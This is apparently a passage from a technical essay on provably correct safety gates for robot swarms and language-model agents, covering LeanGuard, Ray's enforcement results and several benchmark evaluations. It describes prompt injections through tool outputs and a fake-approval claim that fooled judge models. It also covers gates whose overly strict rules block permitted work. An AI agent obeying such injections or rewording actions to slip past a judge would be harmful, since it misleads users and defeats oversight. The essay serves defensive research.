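2. If B already contains every state that φ describes, stop and answer "safe".
3. If φ describes a possible starting state, stop and answer "unsafe".
4. Add φ to B. Replace φ with a formula for all the states from which one step can lead to φ, and return to step 2.

The tests in steps 2 and 3 use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula true. In the aisle example, the search goes through the following formulas, where each number is a minimum.

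| Round | Correct gate | Faulty gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 robots inside | 2 robots inside |
| 1 | 1 inside, 1 waiting, lock clear | 1 inside, 1 waiting, lock clear |
| 2 | Nothing new: safe | 1 inside, 2 waiting |
| 3 | | 3 waiting, lock clear: unsafe |

With the correct gate, the lock can be clear while a robot is inside only if two robots were inside earlier, a case round 0 already covers. With the faulty gate, a withdrawal can also clear the lock. Round 3 then reaches a possible starting state with three waiting robots, so the search finds the necessary number of robots without anyone setting it in advance.

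### When the search gives a correct answer and when it stops

The main theorem concerns interleaved systems, in which some agents act at each step and the others may stay idle. In these systems, every answer the search returns is correct, and if an unsafe state is reachable, the search finds it. Felli and colleagues call these properties soundness and completeness. The theorem doesn't cover whether a gate blocks safe actions, and the search may run forever on a safe system.

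In concurrent systems, every agent that can act must do so, and the rules include conditions on all agents at once. The method approximates these conditions by allowing runs in which agents silently drop out, so a "safe" answer is still correct, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm.

The corridor gate's test, "the target cell is free", is a condition on all agents, because it means that no robot is in that cell. If an engineer instead writes the gate to keep a lock or a table of reserved cells in the environment, the gate can test that record alone, and the exact theorem applies.

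For an interleaved system, the search always stops if all the conditions are local, meaning that they never directly compare the variables of two different agents. "Robot 1 is in cell A and robot 2 is in cell A" is local, but "robot 1 and robot 2 are in the same cell" is not. On a finite grid, an engineer can make the second condition local by rewriting it as "both robots are in cell A, or both are in cell B", and so on for every cell. Such a list does not work for the simulated Turing machine, because its agents have to recognise their neighbours in a row of unlimited length.

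### A cannon and a railway tunnel

Felli and colleagues tried their method on a swarm of robots attacking a position that a cannon defends. Each robot must pass through one of two waypoints. The cannon can block one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fire at the other. If every shot destroys all the robots at a waypoint, the cannon has a plan that defeats any number of attackers. If a shot is only sure to destroy one robot, two robots that move together may get through.

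In the timed experiment, the cannon could take any action, including bad ones. The search took 2.7 seconds on a 2015 laptop and found a successful attack in which the cannon blocks one waypoint, the robots move to the other, the cannon blocks that one too late, and the robots reach the target.

The second example is closer to a safety gate. Any number of ordinary and priority trains share a tunnel, and a controller uses traffic lights to admit one train at a time. The search proved in 6.7 seconds that two trains can never be in the tunnel together, however many trains use it.

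The check gets harder with the number of kinds of train, not the number of trains. With four templates for ordinary trains, the search took 58 seconds. With six, the safety rule would have needed 27 alternatives, and the model checker accepts only nine. In the cannon example, three kinds of robot required more than 800,000 calls to the solver, and four kinds required about four million.

The tunnel experiment checked only for collisions, so a controller that kept every light red would also have passed. A second search could detect such a controller by using "a train is in the tunnel" as the target instead of the unsafe states. In an interleaved system, an "unsafe" answer would then come with a real run in which the controller admits a train. This would show that the controller can admit a train for some number of trains, but not for every number.

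### What a gate's memory can enforce

Payment amounts and the number of recipients, like the number of agents, can grow without limit. Ray therefore considers gates with a fixed number of internal states, a few registers for data such as a user's name, and counters, including one for each recipient or other key.

Ray's earlier result applies to these gates. A gate can be both sound and transparent for a safety property if and only if it can recognise the property's acceptable histories using its memory.

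The restriction to safety properties has the same cause as in Schneider's example of the paying customer. If a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, a transparent gate has to admit the payment, and it can't undo the payment if no confirmation comes. Every other policy that isn't a safety property can also be violated by some endless history in which the gate never reaches a step it may refuse. Ray shows that letting the gate decide at random or replace one action with another doesn't help. A mechanism that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this policy, but Ray's gates have to decide immediately.

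The condition on memory has a short proof, because the gate itself can recognise the acceptable histories. A history is acceptable exactly when the gate, given its actions one at a time, lets every action through unchanged.

### A policy that a gate can enforce but nobody can analyse

A policy author may want to know whether a rule can ever block anything. Ray calls a policy nontrivial if it forbids at least one finite history. No algorithm can decide this for all policies with two counters that have no upper limit, can go up and down, and can be tested for zero.

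The proof again encodes a computer as a policy. Two such counters and a finite program can carry out any computation. In Ray's policy, each "tick" action executes one instruction of the program, and the policy forbids the tick that would make the program halt. The policy therefore blocks a tick exactly if the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program. A gate can still enforce the policy easily, because it only has to execute one instruction per tick.

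Ray also identifies a useful class of policies for which the question is decidable. In these policies, counters only go up, and each test compares one counter with a fixed number, perhaps after adding the amount in the current action to the counter. A rule about one recipient may use only that recipient's records, and separate parts of the policy can't refer to each other. This class covers spending caps, rate limits, authentication before access and a ban on sending anything after a user revokes permission.

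The ban on comparing counters is necessary. If a policy could compare two rising counters, their difference would act as a counter that goes both up and down, and testing the two for equality would act as a zero test on that counter.

For policies in this class, an algorithm can decide nontriviality in polynomial space, meaning its memory use grows at most polynomially with the length of the written policy. It may still take a long time, because a short policy can allow many different totals. For example, a cap of one million takes seven digits to write but allows about a million totals.

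### A spending cap for any number of recipients

Suppose payments are whole units of money and no recipient may receive more than three units in a day. Any payment of four or more units exceeds the cap, whatever the recipient has already received, so a check can treat all such payments as one case. This leaves 16 decisions, because the recipient may have already received zero, one, two or three units, and the new payment may be one, two, three, or at least four units.

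| Total so far | Pay 1 | Pay 2 | Pay 3 | Pay 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Admit | Admit | Admit | Block |
| 1 | Admit | Admit | Block | Block |
| 2 | Admit | Block | Block | Block |
| 3 | Block | Block | Block | Block |

The analysis also has to follow payments that a gate would refuse, in order to decide whether the policy can block anything. It merges all totals above three into one value, "over the cap". This doesn't affect the result, because payments only add to the total, so a total over the cap stays over it. Merging would not work with refunds, because a refund of two units would bring a total of four back under the cap but not a total of 5,000.

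Checking one recipient is enough to cover any number of them, so the cutoff is in effect one. If a history takes some recipient over the cap, deleting every payment to the others leaves a shorter history that still takes that recipient over. Conversely, anything that can happen to one recipient can happen to any other. Ten recipients have 4¹⁰ combinations of totals within the cap, or about a million, but the four totals in the table cover them all.

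A new day also needs no special treatment, because the policy keeps a separate total for each pair of recipient and day, and each day's totals start at zero. A trusted clock has to supply the date.

With this method, an engineer can check the real cap of 10,000 instead of assuming that a model with a cap of three represents it. There are 10,001 possible totals and 10,001 cases for the payment, which combine to give about 100 million decisions. A program that checks a million a second would finish in under two minutes. The result covers the policy, but not necessarily the code that implements it. For example, detecting a bug that files payments under the wrong recipient would require a test with at least two recipients.

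### One formula for many states

Backward search is one form of symbolic search, which handles whole sets of states as formulas and can also run forwards. In the ten-cell corridor with five robots, the condition that the robots stand in their original order describes all 252 reachable placements. With 50 robots in 100 cells, the same condition describes about 10²⁹ placements. To check the condition, a solver only has to confirm that no move the gate allows can change the order.

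A formula for the exact set of reachable states may be too complicated to compute. An abstraction simplifies the model by dropping details. For the aisle, it might reduce the number of robots inside to none, one or several, and do the same for the number waiting. With the correct gate, either nobody is inside and the lock is clear, or one robot is inside and the lock is set. In each case, none, one or several robots may be waiting, so six abstract states cover every number of robots, and none of them contains a collision.

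This abstraction adds behaviour. If several robots are waiting and one withdraws, the model must allow for either one or several remaining. It therefore includes runs in which a hundred robots withdraw one after another, even though this cannot happen in a real system of three robots.

Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, call a model that adds behaviour in this way a may-abstraction. Their tool removes chosen variables from each agent's description. It first estimates which values a variable can take at each point in the agent's program, then replaces every step that depends on the variable with one copy for each possible value. This avoids building the full state graph, which may be too large. They tested the method on a model of postal voting.

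Anything true on every run of a may-abstraction is also true on every run of the real system, because each real run has a counterpart in the abstract model. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for systems with clocks, provided that matching states also have matching clock values. A gate would need this result if, for example, its approvals expired after a deadline.

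### Why soundness survives abstraction more easily

An abstraction can remove information needed to check some rules, as the warehouse gate shows. Under the reconstruction given earlier, its model has 96 states with a battery of six units, and would have about 28,000 with a battery of 1,000. If an engineer drops the charge from the model, 56 placements of the robots remain, and the robots can move even without charge. If the gate still prevents every collision and keeps both robots out of the hazard in this version, it does so for a battery of any size. The rule that the charge never falls below zero needs a separate check, because this version doesn't track charge.

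The smaller model can't show that the robots can do useful work. It may contain a delivery that takes eight moves when the real battery lasts for six. It can also hide wrongful refusals. Suppose a faulty gate refuses every move once the charge drops to three units. Every move still appears in the smaller model, because the gate allows it at a higher charge, so the gate would pass the check even though it strands the robots halfway through their work.

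Proving that a useful run exists requires the opposite kind of model, which Jamroga and Kim call a must-abstraction. It contains only behaviour that the real system certainly has, so any useful run in it is real. But it may leave out too much. For example, if the engineer drops the charge and keeps only the moves that are possible at every charge level, the robots can only wait, because they can't move with an empty battery.

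The model of Ray's spending cap avoids this trade-off because it merges only totals that lead to the same answer for every later payment. This merging neither adds nor removes behaviour that matters to the gate, so checking the merged model can establish both soundness and completeness. The battery's charge levels can't be merged this way, since each additional unit of charge allows one more move.

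## LeanGuard, a gate proved correct for every history

A gate that enforces a spending cap needs to store only one total per recipient and day. Other rules depend on more of the history, such as whether the customer approved this exact refund and whether the agent has already sent it. For such rules, an engineer can check the gate without any search by proving that its code gives the right answer for histories of any length. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) did this for a gate that checks the tool calls of language-model agents. They used Lean to write both the policies and the program that evaluates them.

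### How the gate decides

A LeanGuard policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that the call must meet, and a prohibition blocks an action outright. The gate considers the rules that apply to a call c and decides as follows:

admit(c) ⇔ at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and no rule returns an error.

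The last condition deals with missing evidence. Suppose a requirement states that the order must not be cancelled, and the shop's database returns no status. A naive evaluator would find that "status = cancelled" is false, negate that result and admit the call. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses the call.

Rules can also refer to earlier events, using three operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
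|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS p | p held at the preceding relevant event | The last event for this order was a status lookup |
| ONCE p | p held at some earlier event | The agent has looked up this reservation |
| SINCE p q | q held at some earlier event, and p has held ever since | The customer has logged in and has not logged out |

A policy author can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events that concern one customer, conversation or order.

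In one of Sankar and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to exchange an item. A tool's output contains a planted instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card, and an agent without a gate obeys it. LeanGuard takes its facts from the shop's database and its own log, never from text in a tool's output. It refuses the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms a corrected exchange, and the gate admits it. The confirmation is valid once, for that exact action. The gate also logs each admitted call before the tool runs, so an agent can't repeat a single-use action while its result is still unknown.

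### What the proof establishes

Sankar and colleagues use LeanLTL, a Lean library for logic about sequences of events, to define what each rule means, separately from the program that evaluates it. They then prove that the evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies that definition.

The proof for ONCE uses induction on the length of the history. ONCE p is defined as true if p holds at some event in the history. An evaluator can test the newest event and, if p fails there, repeat the test on the earlier events. On an empty history, both the definition and the evaluator give false. If they agree on all histories of n events, they also agree on all histories of n + 1, because either p holds at the newest event, which makes both true, or the answer depends only on the other n events. They therefore agree on histories of every length, with no need to choose a bound. The full theorem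 covers every policy in the language, so a new rule doesn't need a new proof.

"Exactly when" makes the gate both sound and complete for its Lean policy. However, the policy by definition denies calls with missing evidence. If the database fails to return a status, the gate refuses even a harmless cancellation and still counts as complete.

The proof also doesn't verify the basic predicates, such as the test of whether an order belongs to the customer. The evaluator and the definition both use these predicates, so the theorem would hold even if one were wrong. Similarly, the warehouse check couldn't detect a mistake shared by the gate and its judge.

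Lean itself can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus, very short proof of the theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. LeanGuard's build script rejects theorems that rely on placeholders or unusual axioms, but it relies on Lean to check the rest. A verified program also depends on unproved code when it runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with generated inputs. In 105 million executions the verified code had no memory errors, but the tests exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime underneath it.

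### Five agents with and without the gate

The team tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A language model drafted Lean rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected them. The final set had 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks once under each of three arrangements.

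| | No gate | Gate, refusal only | Gate, refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed something | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes flagged by a judge model | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes. The rules forbid, for example, cancelling a flight that has already left or changing a booking without looking it up first. The true number may be higher, because the team could not determine afterwards whether customers had consented.

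The zeros follow from the design, since the same rules determine which calls run and which count as forbidden. Sankar and colleagues also compared LeanGuard with two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent. Forbidden calls took effect in 1.6 per cent of episodes with ToolSafe, 2.6 per cent with Progent and 2.0 per cent with no guardrail. But the researchers scored these episodes with LeanGuard's rules too, so the comparison doesn't show that those rules are better.

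Task completion is more informative because the proof doesn't determine it. Completion fell by 3.8 percentage points when the gate refused actions without explanation. When the gate also returned the broken rule and a hint, completion fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Most of the loss was in the shop, where completion fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent even when the gate gave reasons.

The gate refused some calls that the written policy allows. Two Lean rules are stricter than the policy text, and they alone stopped 164 calls. Another 72 calls failed because of a fault in handling price precision. Together these make up about 14 per cent of the 1,702 calls the gate stopped.

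### Where the judge and the gate disagree

The judge model reads the conversation and the written policy, and flags any executed call it classifies as a violation. With the gate in place, it would flag nothing if the Lean rules captured the whole policy and the judge made no errors. It still flagged 75 episodes when the gate gave bare refusals and 88 when the gate gave reasons. These episodes contained 182 flagged calls, all of which the gate had admitted.

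| Reason for the judge's objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| Disputes a confirmation that the gate had on record | 71 |
| Lacks facts that the gate had, such as a customer's trip abroad | 37 |
| Objects to a transfer to a human agent | 23 |
| Objects to the order in which the agent handled requests | 23 |
| Wants consent for an action that needs no recorded confirmation | 18 |
| Other behaviour that no Lean rule covers | 5 |
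| Objects to a call that only reads data | 5 |

Some of these are clearly the judge's errors. The written policy doesn't regulate the order of requests, and good evidence supported the gate's decision to let customers abroad switch on roaming. The judge is also the largest of the five models tested, so it grades some of its own output.

Others involve rules that are in the written policies but not in the Lean policy, so the gate can't enforce them. These rules restrict when an agent may transfer a customer to a person, cap the total extra data a customer may buy, and require the agent to collect all the items before an exchange.

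The disputes about confirmation are harder to settle. In a real shop, the customer would press a button on a trusted screen, but in the test a separate model call simulated that screen from the conversation. An audit found that this call sometimes recorded consent wrongly, and one record omitted the customer's payment limit. The proof guarantees that a matching confirmation exists, but not that the customer gave it. The fall from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent is therefore a rough measure of the gate's benefit, and the remaining 5.6 per cent is not the gate's failure rate.

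### How much of a written policy can become rules

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, went through the policies of three agent benchmarks sentence by sentence. For τ²-bench, they judged that ordinary program checks could enforce 42 of 51 requirements. Across all three benchmarks, they judged that such checks could enforce 74 per cent of requirements, nearly all with simple checks such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on a ticket.

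The rest concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One rule tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest a precise substitute that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that perfectly, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for the delay". A proof about the gate would apply only to the substitute, not to the original rule.

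Using a language model to translate the text can make the formal policy cover more of it. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) have one model write rules in Cedar, a language for permissions, while a critic checks them. On a medical benchmark, their rules covered substantially more of the written specification than earlier hand-coded ones. According to Yu and colleagues, the critic runs Cedar's analyser, which can find rules that conflict or have no effect. The analyser compares the rules with each other, so it can pass a consistent set that misreads the text. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns of the same gap for its own logical rules and recommends testing them with scenarios that someone else has written, because "determinism is not the same as correctness".

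### A complete gate that stops most useful work

The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In a direct attack, the harmful instruction is in the request, and in an indirect attack it is hidden in data that the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues gave each session permission to read public data and the customer's own records, but not to change anything. With refusals that included reasons, the success rate fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent for direct attacks and from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent for indirect ones. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

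| Domain | Harmless tasks, no gate | Harmless tasks, gate | Direct attacks, no gate | Direct attacks, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| File system | 22.2% | 3.0% | None tested | None tested |

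The gate was correct to refuse those calls, because its policy doesn't let an agent without write permission book a flight or trade a share, and the proof of completeness still holds. Agents completed 1,918 harmless tasks only without the gate. With it, 94 per cent of these tasks failed because the gate refused a call to register a patient or make some other change that the session had no authority to make. A search like Agenra's, run before the experiment with "the agent completes a booking" as the useful event, would have found no run in which that event occurs.

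The same restriction inflates the measured protection, since an agent that can't write can't follow an attacker's instruction to write. Telecom is the fairest test because its harmless tasks rarely need changes. There the gate stopped nearly all direct attacks with no measurable loss in harmless tasks completed. Telecom also accounts for 437 of the 644 harmless tasks that agents completed with the gate. All these percentages leave out episodes without a verdict, which were more common with the gate.

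Hong and colleagues' agents had permission to do their jobs, and the gates did no such damage. GPT-4o completed 48 per cent of τ²-bench's airline tasks with the checks and 36 per cent without them, although that gain could be due to chance. On a benchmark for in-car assistants, GPT-5's score rose from 59 to 72 per cent with the checks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent learns from an error message what to try next.

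Similarly, LeanGuard gives reasons for its refusals, which on τ²-bench raised the number of refused actions that agents later carried out properly from 34 to 48. Lean can also search for a corrected call itself. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent asks for 70, Lean can propose 40 and prove that the policy permits it, provided the task allows a smaller amount. In a replay of past refusals, the search repaired 88 of the 252 caused by wrong argument values, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. No agent has yet received these repairs while working.

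LeanGuard admitted no call that changed anything in the 289 DTap attacks that succeeded despite it, and in 158 of them it admitted no call at all. The harm was in the agent's reply, which LeanGuard doesn't check. For example, the agent gave a false bill amount or asked for passport details under a pretext. A gate on replies would have to judge what a text means, and a database lookup can't do that.

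### When a rule depends on a fallible judge

Suppose the classifier in Ray's email assistant rates each email's risk of containing personal data as low, medium or high. It rates 70 per cent of emails that contain personal data as high, 20 per cent as medium and 10 per cent as low. For harmless emails the proportions are reversed.

| The gate blocks | Personal data missed | Harmless emails blocked |
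|---|---|---|
| High only | 30% | 10% |
| Medium and high | 10% | 30% |
| Medium, high and a random half of low | 5% | 65% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

Plotting the two error rates against each other gives the judge's error curve, and Ray shows that this curve is the exact limit for a single decision. For any permitted rate of misses, no gate that uses the same scores can block fewer harmless emails than the curve shows. The proof applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result that the best rule first blocks the scores most common among violations relative to harmless emails. Better program logic around the judge can't move the curve, but a judge that has and uses more information can.

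Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. When Ray set the threshold for a target of missing at most 10 per cent of violations, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, one of the better judges, missed 1 per cent but blocked 78 per cent of harmless instructions. With a target of 5 per cent, all 23 gates blocked everything.

That last result reflects a shortage of data more than bad judges. The method takes n known violations and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score among them, where k is (n + 1) times the target, rounded down. Each half of the test data held only 17 or 18 violations, so at a 5 per cent target k is zero and the method blocks everything by default. It needs at least 19 violations to do anything else.

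An attacker can also influence the score. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, Gemma's miss rate at a fixed threshold rose from 23 to 80 per cent. Seven of the ten other judges tested also had clearly higher miss rates. The same claim would not affect a LeanGuard rule that looks up the approval in a trusted record.

### Blocking changes what the agent tries next

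LeanGuard's proof holds whatever the agent proposes, including after a refusal. One of the Qwen models made 271 blocked calls on τ²-bench for only 141 different actions, and the repeats did no harm because the gate again refused any call that still lacked evidence. Repeats are riskier with a fallible judge. If the judge misses 10 per cent of violations and an agent rewords the email after each refusal, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of five independent attempts gets through.

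Recordings of agents without a gate can't show how they will react to one. Ray proves this with two systems in which an agent makes two proposals and the judge's score carries no information. In a version with simple numbers, the first proposal is a violation half the time. If the gate admits it, the second is harmless in both systems. If the gate blocks it, the second is harmless in system A but a violation half the time in system B.

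Without a gate, the two systems produce the same records. A gate that must never admit a violation has to block every first proposal in both. In A it can then admit the second, so it blocks one harmless action every two runs on average. In B it has to block the second as well, which raises the average to one per run. A designer therefore can't determine from the ungated records how many harmless actions the gate will block.

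Ray also ran an agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without gates. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of all calls, and task success fell from 25 to 18 per cent. A lighter gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and left 30 successful attacks.

In a second comparison of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and five only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray concludes that blocking one action sometimes led the agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but Ray also reports that reruns of the same episodes varied slightly, so some of the 22 may be due to chance.

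### When the model leaves something out

Some gates apply exact rules to facts that a language model prepares. *VEPA* (2026) uses a model to turn requests and tool outputs into structured records, and acknowledges that the model may make errors. Yu and colleagues note that VeriGuard verifies its policy code in advance but has a model fill in the code's arguments at run time. In both systems, a correct rule can give a wrong answer if the model misreads an email.

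*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps language models out of the checking step. The agent must express each action as a record with fixed fields, and a fixed dictionary translates the record into a logical formula. Z3, an SMT solver, then tests whether the formula is consistent with the current state and the safety rules. Because the formula comes from the same record that the system executes, the agent can't declare one action and perform another.

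LeanGuard's safety proof is an induction over the agent's actions. The step for admitted actions assumes "Structured Intent Fidelity", which means that the real action does what the formula describes and has no other effects. Without this assumption, the induction shows only that the gate's own record of the world stays safe.

One of the LeanGuard examples limits an agent's transfers to 500 a day. Suppose the agent has already sent 450 and tries to send 50 more, and the bank charges a fee of 5. If the model doesn't include fees, the gate admits the transfer and the real total is 505.

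Adding an unknown fee to the formula would not be enough. The solver checks whether the action *can* be consistent with the limit, and it can if the fee is zero. A safe gate has to check whether any possible fee would break the limit. The two checks lead to the same decision only if the formula determines the result, as it does in Wu and colleagues' example without fees.

The example may contain another gap. The proof that an agent can't evade the limit with many small transfers assumes that the running total never falls, but neither of the two stated rules forbids a transfer of −400, which would lower the total. The record format may forbid such transfers. If it doesn't, and the bank ignored the request after the gate had updated its total, the agent could spend an extra 400.

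The tests could hardly reveal such omissions. Wu and colleagues report no successful attacks and no wrongful refusals in the transfer scenario, and they describe how the gate stopped a 12-round attempt to steal data. They present both as illustrations of the mechanism, and they acknowledge that an agent could exploit any danger the rules don't list.

LeanGuard makes the same kind of assumption, since its guarantee holds only if the program that reads the database reports the facts correctly. On DTap, people also wrote 199 contracts that list what each tool does. If a contract can't determine a call's effect, LeanGuard refuses the call. It refused 5,792 calls for this reason, nearly half of them general shell commands, which could do almost anything. This precaution works only when whoever wrote the contract knows that something is missing. If a tool that updates a customer's address also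 emails the old address, and the contract lists only the update, LeanGuard will admit the call without checking who receives the email.
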